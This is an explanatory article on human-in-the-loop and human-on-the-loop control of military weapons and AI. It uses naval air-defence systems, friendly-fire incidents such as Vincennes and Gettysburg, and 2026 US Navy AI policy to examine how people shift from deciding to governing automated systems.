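# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control of military AI, and the move from making decisions to governing them

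## What is the difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop?

"Human in the loop" and "human on the loop" describe two ways of sharing control between a person and an automated system. With a human in the loop, the system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A third phrase, "human out of the loop", covers systems that act when no person can intervene in time. Armed forces apply all three terms to weapons and to software that finds and ranks targets.

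The distinction matters to military planners because fast missiles, drones and software leave little time for a person to approve each action. Under one proposal, particularly for navies, people would govern a system instead of deciding each case. They would set limits on what it may do, monitor its overall behaviour and audit the results.

The vocabulary has spread well beyond weapons. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) finds it in the writing of technology companies and legal scholars, and in White House policy on nuclear weapons. DiNapoli would prefer the US military to adopt "meaningful human control", a proposed standard that requires people to have enough knowledge, time and power to shape the use of force.

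### The decision loop and the kill chain

The loop in these phrases is a repeated cycle of sensing, interpreting, deciding and acting. Armed forces often call it the OODA loop, for observe, orient, decide and act. Each action changes the situation from which the next cycle starts. A gunner who sees a shell fall short, corrects the aim and fires again has completed one cycle.

The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to assessing the strike on it. The US Air Force's version has six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A crew detects something that might be a target, establishes what and where it is, and follows it. Then someone chooses a weapon and approves its use, the weapon fires, and the crew checks what the strike did.

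Machines can take over some of these steps and leave the rest to people. Engineers who study automation divide the work in a similar way, into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each of the four to a different degree. For example, a radar may track aircraft without human help while the crew alone decides whether to shoot. Whether such a system has a human in the loop therefore depends on which step is meant.

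### In, on and out of the loop

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report calling for a ban on "killer robots", sorts robotic weapons into three classes. In-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force only with a human command. On-the-loop weapons do both while supervised by an operator who can override them, and out-of-the-loop weapons do both with no human input. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Don't Be Afraid of the Robots*, a 2019 blog post urging the Navy towards autonomy, summarizes the same classes as a control mechanism, an override mechanism, and little or no human involvement.

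*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes a car whose driver can be in, on or out of the loop. The car asks the driver to confirm every lane change and otherwise stays in its lane, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes. It picks new routes around traffic unless the driver overrides it, which puts the driver on the loop for routing. Its emergency brake works faster than anyone could react, so the driver is out of the loop when it activates, although somebody may have adjusted its sensitivity beforehand.

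The SGR-1, a sentry robot that South Korea installed for testing along the Demilitarized Zone in 2010, is a military example of a system with a human in the loop. Its heat and motion sensors detect people and alert a command centre, where soldiers decide whether to fire its machine gun or grenade launcher. Human Rights Watch reported that the robot could not fire without a human command, but also quoted an engineering journal's report that it had an automatic mode in which it made the decision itself. If so, "human in the loop" described a setting that an operator could change.

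The C-RAM, an American land-based gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, is an on-the-loop case, or probably one. A US Army publication describes a human operator who certifies the target, which sounds like approval. Peter W. Singer, a specialist in robotic warfare whom Human Rights Watch quotes, wrote that in practice the operator has only a veto, and half a second in which to use it. (Warships carry a close relative of this gun, the Phalanx.)

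Human Rights Watch judged in 2012 that fully autonomous weapons, with the human out of the loop, did not yet exist, but it had robots in mind. The sea mine, a much older device, fits the plain meaning of "out of the loop" well enough, since it explodes when a passing ship sets off its sensor and the crew that laid it may be hundreds of miles away.

### Where the terms came from

"Human in the loop" began as an engineering term that did not imply moral supervision. In *Human Where?*, Anderson and Fort (2022) traced the phrase to 1950s research on missile fire control. The earliest exact use they found in print is in a 1958 report from the US Naval Research Laboratory, though they suspect engineers were already saying it in the 1940s.

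Control engineers in that research treated the person as a component. They wanted equations for the whole system, including the operator, but operators were hard to describe because people adapt to whatever machine they are given. In 1954, two of the researchers, Birmingham and Taylor, advised designers to ask for human behaviour "no more complex than that of a simple amplifier". They also thought that mechanical parts should replace people wherever feasible. This literature already included monitoring a machine for safety, but as a separate job. The phrase "man out of the loop" was in use by 1963, when Joseph Shea, an Apollo programme manager, listed it among the catchphrases of the day.

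A second line of research studied the monitoring job as supervisory control, in which the supervisor directs a partly automatic machine and leaves the moment-to-moment steering to it. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed this kind of control for remotely operated undersea vehicles in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Sheridan's *Automation* lists a supervisor's tasks as planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning. The list is a fair description of what a human on the loop does, and planning and learning are also part of the governance role.

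The phrase "on the loop" came later. Anderson and Fort's earliest example, from 2000, uses it in a different sense and concerns touch-feedback devices for exploring virtual museum objects. By 2009 the US Air Force was using it in roughly today's sense. Human Rights Watch quotes the Air Force's forecast that people would increasingly be on the loop, "monitoring the execution of certain decisions", while machines made combat decisions within legal and policy constraints.

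The terms entered the public argument over autonomous weapons in late 2012. *Losing Humanity* was published on 19 November, and two days later the US Department of Defense issued its first public directive on autonomy in weapons, which used different terms. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) matched the two sets of terms. An on-the-loop weapon is what the directive calls a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system". An out-of-the-loop weapon is an "autonomous weapon system", but the directive uses that name for supervised weapons too. An American official can therefore call a weapon autonomous even when a person at the console can override it.

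European bodies added a fourth label, "human in command". The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body of the EU, called for a human-in-command approach to AI in a 2017 opinion. The opinion's rapporteur, Catelijne Muller, explains in the EESC's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence*, that people should control "if, when and how" they use AI, in addition to any technical control of the machine. The European Commission's expert group on AI included the idea in its 2019 ethics guidelines. According to *Human Agency and Oversight*, the group defined it as the ability to oversee a system's overall activity, including its social and legal effects, and to decide when and how to use the system.

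In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) describe ultimate authority over a system's objectives and name defence as a field that needs it. An admiral who decides what a fleet may use a system for, and when to withdraw it, is in command in this sense without seeing individual engagements. But the paper's example is a researcher who approves, changes or rejects an AI system's safety predictions in a clinical trial, which looks much more like a human in the loop.

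The older labels have also changed meaning. The Commission's expert group defines in the loop as being able to intervene in every decision cycle, which would include a person who holds only a veto. It defines on the loop as being able to intervene during design and to monitor the system in operation. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, a paper on military command and control, give the human on the loop control over planning only, and reserve the power to start or stop the automation for the human in the loop. An operator who can halt a gun in mid-engagement is therefore in the loop by their definition but on the loop by Human Rights Watch's.

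Part of the confusion comes from older uses of the term. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) finds three traditions behind current usage. In aviation, the human in the loop is the user who must prevent unintended harm. In the weapons debate, it is the person who authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning, the person whose feedback trains the model.

### What happens when nobody responds

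Baum and Laux avoid the spatial metaphor by asking what the system does if the person does nothing. If it cannot produce its output without a human contribution, the person is in the loop and works as what they call a gate. If the system goes ahead anyway, the person is on the loop and works as a switch, able to redirect the process. A compulsory sign-off counts as a gate even if it has become routine. Someone who watches and chooses not to step in is still on the loop, because the output would have been the same without them.

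Older classifications blur this difference. The levels-of-automation scale, which came out of supervisory-control research, ranks systems by how much authority the machine has. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". These levels are only one step apart on the scale, but Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between them, and some arithmetic supports their argument.

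The numbers here are illustrative and don't describe a real weapon. Suppose a system proposes engagements and a share *e* of them are wrong, for example because the supposed attacker is a civilian aircraft. A person judges a share *r* of the proposals in time, and this share is the same for right and wrong proposals. When the person judges a wrong proposal, they reject it with probability *c*. For simplicity, suppose they never reject a right one.

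In the loop, a wrong strike happens only when a proposal is wrong, the person reaches it in time, and the person lets it through. The share of wrong strikes is

*e · r · (1 − c)*

and valid proposals that nobody reaches in time lapse, so the share of missed valid engagements is

*(1 − e) · (1 − r)*.

On the loop, every wrong proposal goes ahead unless the person both reaches it and rejects it. Wrong strikes come to

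*e · (1 − r · c)*

and the system misses no valid engagements.

Take 100 proposals with *e* = 0.1, *r* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.6. Ten are wrong and ninety are valid. The person in the loop reaches five of the wrong ones and approves two of those, while 45 valid engagements lapse for want of an answer. Put the same person, with the same skill, on the loop: three of the ten wrong engagements get a veto, seven go ahead, and so do all ninety valid ones. Changing only *r* gives these outcomes:

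| Share judged in time (*r*) | In the loop: wrong strikes | In the loop: valid ones missed | On the loop: wrong strikes | On the loop: valid ones missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 45 | 7 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

When the person has time to review everything (*r* = 1), the two arrangements are equivalent, because the power to veto has the same effect as the power to approve. When the person has no time at all, a weapon with a human in the loop never fires, while one with a human on the loop behaves as if nobody were there. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon with a human on the loop as "fully autonomous" if the supervision is so limited that the weapon is effectively out of the loop.

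Moving from approval to veto adds *e(1 − r)* wrong strikes and recovers *(1 − e)(1 − r)* valid ones. Both changes come entirely from the proposals nobody reviewed. Neither depends on *c*, because a person who is better at spotting errors prevents the same number of wrong strikes in either position. Skill is still worth having, but in this model it gives no reason to prefer one position to the other.

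If one proposal in ten is wrong, those unjudged proposals contain nine valid engagements for every wrong one. Letting them proceed is better only if a wrong strike is less than nine times as bad as a missed valid one. If a fraction *e* of proposals is wrong, the threshold is *(1 − e)/e*, so it rises to 99 when one in a hundred is wrong. The case for firing by default is strong when a missile is seconds from a ship's hull, because a missed engagement may destroy the ship and kill everyone aboard. The case is weaker for a suspected fighter in a crowded street, where a wrong strike kills a civilian and a missed one often does little harm because another chance may come.

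The model's weak point is that it holds *r* and *c* fixed when the person changes position, though both probably change. An approver with a long queue may answer faster and look less carefully, which raises *r* and lowers *c*. Baum and Laux, drawing on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article on the "ironies of automation", expect the move onto the loop to make effective oversight harder, because supervisors have to stay vigilant over a process that now runs without their help. Measuring how well people do either job requires experiments.

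### Which loop?

The test of what happens by default works only once someone has specified which decision it applies to. *Principles into Practice* illustrates this with the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile in service since 1991. The pilot picks up an aircraft on radar, establishes that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, finds the aircraft and calculates how to intercept it. The pilot is in the loop if the loop covers the launch, but not if it covers only the final guidance, which the missile handles itself. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) uses the same missile to argue that loop language is ambiguous at best, because many who use it never define the loop they mean.

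The problem is clearer with target lists. A commander might approve a list of fifty buildings in the morning for automated weapons to strike during the day. The commander is a gate for the list, but there may be no gate for each shot. By the afternoon a family may have taken shelter in one of the buildings, so a proposal that was right in the morning is now wrong. In the model's terms, *r* is zero for the question of whether to strike that building now. An official could still truthfully say that a human was in the loop, because the commander approved the list.

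People can also influence a system well before or well after a strike. Baum and Laux count three kinds of involvement as on the loop. In synchronous involvement, a person watches in real time and can stop the action. In asynchronous involvement, a person periodically reviews logs or audits and corrects the system's later behaviour. In anticipatory involvement, a person sets constraints in advance and revises them based on how the system performs. The governance role consists mostly of the last two, neither of which lets anyone stop a strike already under way. Calling all three "on the loop" extends the phrase well beyond an operator ready to override the system, so a statement that people will remain on the loop is ambiguous unless it specifies which kind.

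The term "in the loop" can also mislead because in everyday speech it means being kept informed. *Humanwashing* (2026) distinguishes this information loop from a control loop, in which a person's action feeds back into what the machine does next. An officer who is notified of every strike is in the information loop but may not be in the control loop.

Decision-support software finds, ranks or recommends options and leaves the action to people. On paper this is the safest arrangement, since a person makes every decision, but *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay from the US National Defense University, describes how that person's control can weaken. As the software does more of the filtering and ranking, the operator has less time to think and chooses among options the software has already narrowed. The operator keeps the formal authority but drifts from decision-maker to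 supervisor.

The approval model leaves this problem out. An approver can catch errors only among the proposals on the screen. If the software has dropped a report that would have cleared a suspect, the approver can't recover it by being careful, and *c* falls regardless of the approver's diligence. Baum and Laux ask whether the person could have reached the same judgement by independent means. If not, the system still requires human approval, but the person is checking the software's work against information the software itself supplied. They also hold that someone who clicks "approve" on every case without real judgement is in the loop but provides no oversight, and that a well-prepared supervisor with a working veto may protect people better.

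## How does supervised fire work on a warship?

Navies had people on the loop decades before modern AI. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) traces computerised air defence to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and then to the fear of an atomic air attack on the United States. SAGE, a network of radars and computers that directed American air defence from the late 1950s, automatically turned radar reports into tracks and showed operators which defences could reach each target. The operators then ordered the interception. Later, SAGE could also send updates to the defending units without a person in between.

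The US Navy developed a smaller version for ships, the Naval Tactical Data System. The Aegis combat system, which the Navy conceived in the late 1960s and now carries on its cruisers and destroyers, goes further because it can take an engagement from first radar contact to missile launch with no human input. The Navy normally keeps a person at the last step.

### An engagement, step by step

The crew fights the air battle from the Combat Information Center, a room full of consoles. In a carrier group, one air-defence commander coordinates the ships and aircraft. *Three Simulation Models of Naval Air Defense* describes that job as covering everything from surveillance to engagement, with the carrier as the main thing to protect. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Methods for Use in Kill Chain Functions* (Burns, Collier and colleagues, 2021) divides the naval kill chain into 28 functions,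 but six are enough to follow one engagement.

The first is detection. The Aegis radar steers its beams electronically from fixed panels, so it can search, track and guide missiles at the same time, and it can follow more than 100 targets. Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, a Naval War College paper by a serving commander, notes that coastal clutter and a turbulent atmosphere can still make a radar report objects that don't exist or miss ones that do.

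In tracking, the computer joins successive radar returns into a single moving object and gives it a number, position, course, speed and altitude. Other ships and aircraft send their own tracks over a datalink, and the computers compare tracks to identify those that describe the same object.

Identification is harder. The ship sends a coded radio query called IFF ("identification friend or foe"), and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. Airliners answer on a civilian code. An object that doesn't answer may be an enemy or a friend with a broken transponder, or the ship's own equipment may be faulty. The crew therefore also checks the object's speed, altitude, route and electronic emissions, and may call it by radio, before labelling it friend, unknown or hostile.

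The next step is to rank the threats. A fast object heading for the carrier matters more than a slow one flying away, and the computer can estimate how close each will pass if it holds its course. To assign a weapon, Aegis calculates an intercept and chooses one that suits the target, such as the long-range SM-2 missile or the shorter-range Evolved Sea Sparrow.

The last function is firing. On American ships, a key-operated Fire Inhibit Switch can disable the missile launchers, whatever the software recommends. Montgomery describes the switch as part of a design that deliberately puts a human between the machine's work and the launch.

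### From manual to automatic

Crews can automate these functions separately. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) found the Aegis modes very similar to those of Patriot, the US Army's land-based air-defence system.

| Aegis setting | What the system does | What the crew does | Patriot equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Displays tracks | Labels each track and decides whether to engage | Manual identification |
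| IFF, identification and drop-track doctrine | Queries and labels tracks, and removes likely clutter | Decides whether to engage | Automatic identification (no clutter removal listed) |
| Auto SM | Picks out threats and alerts the crew | Orders each engagement | Semi-automatic engagement |
| Auto-Special | Fires at threats that meet set parameters | Watches and can halt an engagement | Automatic engagement |

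Auto SM keeps a human in the loop for the decision to fire, while Auto-Special puts one on the loop. In either setting, the drop-track function can hide a real aircraft from the crew because the aircraft looks like weather.

Patriot and Aegis are similar systems, but the Army and Navy use them differently. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, while the Navy prefers that people decide whether to fire. Several sailors help identify a track, and they can do so manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode.

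Montgomery interviewed Aegis operators and found two reasons for the Navy's habit. Officers regard lethal force as the captain's decision, and they don't fully trust the system, partly because they find it hard to predict how its rules will interact.

### Writing the rules

Those rules are called doctrine statements. Each is an if-then instruction that a crew member enters at a console, and it can refer to a track's position, speed, course, altitude, identity and IFF response. Before a deployment, the crew studies the threats it is likely to meet and writes statements to match. The crew should revise them when the ship moves to another region.

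For example, a rule (with invented numbers) might be to engage any airborne track that is inbound, within 20 nautical miles, below 1,000 feet, faster than 500 knots and not giving a friendly IFF reply. This rule would exclude an airliner climbing through 10,000 feet because it is too high, and a fighter returning to the carrier at 300 knots because it is too slow.

Suppose the enemy starts sending drones that fly at 100 knots, and the crew lowers the speed threshold to catch them. The returning fighter, once low and close, then meets every condition except the last, so only a working IFF exchange protects it.

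The person who typed the new number made a decision about every aircraft that would fly home that week, without seeing any of them. This is a form of governance that Baum and Laux call anticipatory involvement. It is demanding because the person writing the rule has to think of the friendly aircraft that might fit it as well as the missiles that should.

The crew can switch modes as the threat changes. They might require human approval for every shot during a peacetime patrol through busy airspace, then switch to Auto-Special when a mass attack leaves too little time for approvals. The mode determines what happens if nobody responds, so choosing it can matter more than anything an operator does afterwards.

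Crews govern the Phalanx in much the same way, but with fewer choices. This 20-millimetre gun is a ship's last defence against missiles. It has its own search and tracking radars, and it also tracks its own shells so that it can correct its aim while firing. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from ARI, an American group that campaigns on AI policy, lists Phalanx with Aegis and Patriot among systems that can select and engage targets under defined conditions without a human. In automatic mode the gun fires when a target meets its criteria, while in manual mode it waits for an operator. An automatic engagement lasts seconds, so the useful human decision is usually whether to put the gun in automatic mode.

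### When people decided to fire

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The captain, Will Rogers III, was the human in the loop, and he authorised the launch while his ship was also fighting Iranian speedboats.

The airliner had taken off late from Bandar Abbas, whose airport was also a military air base. It was climbing along a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian code. Sailors on Vincennes wrongly associated a military code with it, got no reply to their radio warnings and classified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter. They then reported that it was descending towards the ship. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat.

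The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had supplied accurate data, including the aircraft's climb, and official inquiries named human error under stress as the main cause. Montgomery concludes that the passengers might have lived if the crew had relied on Aegis. Relying on its altitude reading might have saved them, but an automatic mode would not necessarily have done so. A doctrine statement that required a descending aircraft would have excluded flight 655, but one that required only an unidentified aircraft inbound from Bandar Abbas might have matched it.

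The captain of the frigate USS Sides, which was 18 nautical miles away and had a less advanced radar, also judged correctly that the aircraft was no threat. So the mistake came from something about the Vincennes crew, its situation or its equipment, not from human judgement as such. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, puts much of the blame on the equipment.

The Aegis display did not indicate whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Operators had to compare altitude readings taken at different times, in their heads or on a scratch pad. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier versions of the system, had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the 1970s.

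Aegis may also have misled the crew by reusing a track number. By one reconstruction, it merged its track of the airliner with a report from Sides, gave the airliner a new number, and reassigned the old one to an American aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. A sailor who asked about the old number would have received data on an aircraft that really was descending. A simpler explanation is that someone misread the falling range as a falling altitude. Either way, the error was human, but the display made it easy to make. The 153-page official report mentioned the captain more than 70 times and did not mention RCA.

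The machine's information was much worse thirty-six years later, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two SM-2 missiles at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea in the early hours of 22 December 2024. The first missile destroyed one jet after its two crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other. Gettysburg had identified the lost jet as an anti-ship cruise missile of the kind Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing at the carrier's group.

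Gettysburg's Aegis system was among the most modern in service, according to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*. But the ship's IFF equipment had been failing intermittently, and the sailors on watch did not know it wasn't working, according to TWZ's account of the Navy's investigation, *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage to land a helicopter, and restored it only shortly before the shots. Link 16, the datalink that shares aircraft positions, had failed for about three hours that evening, Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports. Observers on Gettysburg believed all the friendly aircraft had landed.

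Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave an earlier account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He relied on people with knowledge of the events and wrote before the Navy released its findings, so the details are less certain. By his account, Aegis automatically sends an IFF query before any missile shot and blocks the shot if the target answers as a friend. This safeguard failed because software faults that nobody had disclosed to the ship were delaying some IFF messages. Another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions and reported it with a button press instead of by voice, and that message got stuck too.

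The human procedures also had a default. Eyer writes that under the alert in force that night, ships were to shoot down anything they had not positively identified as friendly. Kahn and colleagues quote similar advice from a 1991 Navy training manual for when time is short and the correct IFF response does not come: "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". The manual also warns that the IFF equipment may be at fault. Under a rule like this, an equipment failure can make a friendly aircraft a target without anyone making a new judgement about it.

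Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available, and criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also cites too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that people on the cruiser did not challenge the error firmly enough. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. The Navy also found that the IFF software problem affected other ships, and has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults since the incident.

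Neither TWZ nor Air Force Times reports which mode Aegis was in, but the investigation treats the shots as the captain's decision, so the case belongs with Vincennes as an example of human decision. However, the crew of Vincennes should have paid more attention to the computer's data, while the crew of Gettysburg should have trusted it less. A general instruction to trust the computer, or to distrust it, would have helped on one ship and done harm on the other.

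### When people supervised

Supervision also failed in the Gettysburg shootdown, but there the admiral's staff on the carrier was supervising another ship's crew. Under what the Navy calls command by negation, Gettysburg could act without asking and the staff could overrule it, which is on-the-loop control applied to people.

Eyer writes that the admiral or the battle watch captain, the officer on duty, could have stopped the engagement with a word. Air Force Times reports that the watch captain gave no order to hold fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. By then any order was too late, because Gettysburg had fired both missiles within about a minute. Even a quick order might not have helped the second jet, though the ship had also targeted a third and did not fire at it.

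According to Eyer, at least one person on the carrier knew the jet was friendly and said so on the air-defence radio circuit, but not persistently enough to be heard over the noise. The group had the right information and a working veto, but did not act on the information in time to use the veto.

At least some of the Patriot cases of 2003 concern supervision of a machine. Patriot batteries were defending American and allied forces during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, one shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile that destroyed the radar without causing casualties. About a week after that, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed the pilot.

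Accounts differ on which mode Patriot was in during the three incidents. Montgomery says that the Army was running it in a supervised automatic mode, with people able to intervene. Kahn and colleagues say that in some of the incidents it was only in semi-automatic mode, and that a person confirmed an engagement against a wrongly identified track. The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown, which *Machine Failing* quotes, said the crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage, which sounds like a person had to approve the engagement. But after the F/A-18 shootdown, the Army told operators to stop using fully automatic modes, which suggests that some had been using them. It would be wrong to count all three incidents as failures of a human on the loop.

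The distinction may have mattered less in practice than on paper. Army training relied on rote drills and taught operators to react quickly and trust the system. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who studied Patriot for decades, wrote that a semi-automatic system with poorly trained staff is in effect a fully automatic one. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

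The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the incidents in 2005. It blamed poor IFF performance, the lack of a shared picture of the airspace, and an operating philosophy that suited heavy missile attacks. The IFF weakness had already appeared in training exercises, and the board said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It recommended a protocol with more operator oversight and control.

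Its figures show that in the first 30 days of the war, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If, for illustration, the system had mistaken one sortie in 5,000 for a missile, it would have produced about eight false missiles alongside the nine real ones, even though that error rate would be excellent for any classifier. In the model from the previous section, the share of wrong proposals *e* would be close to a half. The same software would have a very low *e* in a mass missile attack with few friendly aircraft nearby. An acceptable automatic mode can therefore become dangerous without any change to the code, and the person who chooses the mode has to notice when the mix of aircraft and missiles changes.

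### How far the record carries over to AI

These accidents show how supervised fire goes wrong, but not how often. Investigators publish long reports on disasters and much less on engagements that went well. More than 30 American surface warships took part in the recent fighting that included the Gettysburg shootdown. The error rate of the Aegis radar is classified.

*Machine Failing* argues that the record is a good guide to military AI, because AI is also software and many of the faults came from how contractors developed the software. They wrote it to a specification and heard from its users only when it was nearly finished. ARI similarly argues that brittleness and opacity in newer systems are problems for designers, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed by the time a system reaches its operators. These arguments apply whether a programmer wrote the rules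 or a machine learned them. A modern classifier can still receive bad IFF data, and its operator can still misread a confusing screen or not be told that a sensor has broken.

The comparison is weaker for the rules. A crew member can read a doctrine statement, ask whether the speed threshold is too low, and change it. A neural network trained on thousands of radar and camera recordings has no written rule that the crew can inspect and edit this way. It may rely on a feature of the recordings that nobody chose, such as the background against which hostile aircraft usually appeared, and work well until the background changes. The crew may have no way to anticipate that failure, because they didn't specify the behaviour.

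Systems that follow written rules can also fail in unexpected ways. Patriot radars that operated close together and followed the same aircraft produced "ghost tracks" of ballistic missiles that did not exist. In the 1991 Gulf War, a timing error that grew with continuous use left a Patriot unable to intercept a Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Engineers could trace that fault to its cause and had already written a correction, but the Army had not yet installed it. With a learned system, it can be much harder to find the cause of an error or to show that retraining has removed it without creating another.

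The targets differ as well. Aegis and Phalanx look mainly for fast objects coming at a ship, and over open water few harmless objects resemble an anti-ship missile. Even so, Aegis crews have mistaken an airliner for a fighter and a fighter for a missile. A system that looks for combatants in a town can't rely on a filter like "inbound, low and faster than 500 knots", because combatants and civilians walk at the same speed. A good record against missiles is therefore weak evidence that the same kind of supervision would be safe in a town.

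A navy could still put written limits around a learned system. The crew might let it fire only within a certain distance, only at objects above a certain speed, and only while someone has confirmed that IFF is working. These limits would restrict where and when the system could make a mistake. Within them, the crew would still depend on classification criteria that it had not written and could not check by reading.

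## Why would the Navy move people from deciding to governing?

A sailor who writes a doctrine statement for Aegis already does a little governing, because the ship's computer then applies that rule to every aircraft it tracks. The US Navy might extend this arrangement to more of its work for four reasons. Missiles may arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. Sensors collect more data than people can read. One operator may have to supervise many uncrewed vessels, and an enemy may cut the operator's link to them.

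The Navy does not seem to have explicitly announced such a move. In its 2026 documents, it commits to adopting AI faster and delegating more, while most officials who discuss the human role promise to keep people involved.

### What Navy leaders have said

The closest official wording is in *C-NOte #4*, a January 2026 message to the fleet from Adm. Daryl Caudle, the Chief of Naval Operations and the U.S. Navy's most senior officer. Caudle describes an "Enhanced Mission Command Framework" for the fleet, which he calls "a governance construct that aligns delegated autonomy level to demonstrated situational competency". This means that a commander who has shown skill in a certain kind of situation gets more freedom to handle it without asking.

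The autonomy in that sentence is people's autonomy. In a speech that the defence publisher Janes reported in February 2026, Caudle said the Navy would drop "rigid hierarchies and constant reach-back" (referring back to a distant headquarters) and rely on commanders who understand the mission and use their initiative. The framework is one way to carry out Caudle's "Hedge Strategy", which combines the main fleet with forces tailored to particular threats. Caudle introduced that strategy in the *Fighting Instructions*, a guide to how the Navy organises, trains, equips and fights, according to U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Chief of Naval Operations Unveils “Fighting Instructions” at U.S. Naval War College* (2026).

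Under this framework, an admiral moves from deciding towards governing, while a ship's captain decides more. Caudle's battle groups will include uncrewed vessels, and someone could adapt the same rule to software by giving a system more freedom as it proved itself in tests, but the message to the fleet does not propose this.

Rear Adm. Susan BryerJoyner, who directs the Warfighting Integration Directorate on Caudle's staff, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *Inside the Navy’s Push for Trustworthy AI at the Tactical Edge* that commanders will always remain part of the decision-making process. BryerJoyner was discussing AI in the Navy's Maritime Operations Centers, the headquarters from which staffs direct fleets, and one of the admiral's main concerns was that the software might make things up. Rear Adm. Paul Spedero of Fleet Forces Command was firmer, telling a Navy League webinar that the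 need for a human in the loop in war "will never go away", according to Seapower's *Admiral*.

Jennifer Edgin, a senior Navy official in information warfare, used the same phrase at the West 2026 conference in San Diego but described a different job. According to the military communications association AFCEA, she said that if a system strays "a little far off field", people can "bring it back to the center line". Under the definitions used here, a person who corrects a system after it drifts is on the loop. BryerJoyner's promise is also looser than it sounds, because being part of the decision-making process could mean approving every strike or having approved a set of rules last month.

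Defense Daily's *Navy AI Expert* reports Sam Tangredi's argument that uncrewed systems will need to make lethal decisions in wartime without direct human input. Tangredi, a retired Navy captain who holds a chair in future warfare at the Naval War College, uses the Triton as one example. People now control this large surveillance drone remotely from the United States.

Tangredi's argument is a forecast by a Navy-paid professor. BryerJoyner, Spedero and Edgin spoke as officials, but a promise made in an interview or on a conference panel doesn't bind their successors. Only Caudle's framework and the Navy's AI strategy are official policy, and the framework concerns delegation among commanders.

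### The 2026 strategy

Acting Secretary of the Navy Hung Cao signed the "Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence", which covers the Navy and the Marine Corps and took effect immediately. The Department of the Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026) announced it on 14 July. The strategy is seven pages long, according to DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy*. Cao writes in the foreword that naval forces had already defeated hundreds of drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles from Iran and its proxies that year, and had to learn from the fighting very quickly.

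The plan for learning faster is the Bits2Effects Cycle. Suppose a destroyer meets a new kind of drone. In the first step, the ship's sensors automatically record the encounter, producing data the Navy might once have thrown away. The second step is to move the recording to a place with enough computing power to process it, which is hard if the ship has a poor connection. The third is to assign the data a security classification and determine who may see it. In the fourth, engineers and operators use the data to develop something useful, such as software that recognises the drone. The fifth is to test the result and send it to the fleet, where its performance provides new data for the first step.

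The Navy will judge the cycle mainly by "mean time to effect", the average time from capturing data to a military response or adaptation. MeriTalk's *Navy Strategy Outlines Roadmap to Weaponize Data, AI* describes the cycle as a tool for finding bottlenecks, because each step depends on the one before. In a made-up example, the five steps take 24 days in all, including ten for classification and four for development. Doubling the speed of development would save only two days, while cutting classification to one day would save nine.

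Classification is also where the strategy most clearly replaces individual human decisions with rules. In August 2025 Stuart Wagner, then the Navy's data chief, complained about people reading security guides to work out what they may share. "It's not going to work in real time", Wagner said (Breaking Defense, 2025). The Navy plans to have an automated classification tool by the end of March 2027. Officials would then write the sharing rules, and software would apply them to each file. This would move officials from deciding to governing, though the decisions are about documents and data, not about firing weapons.

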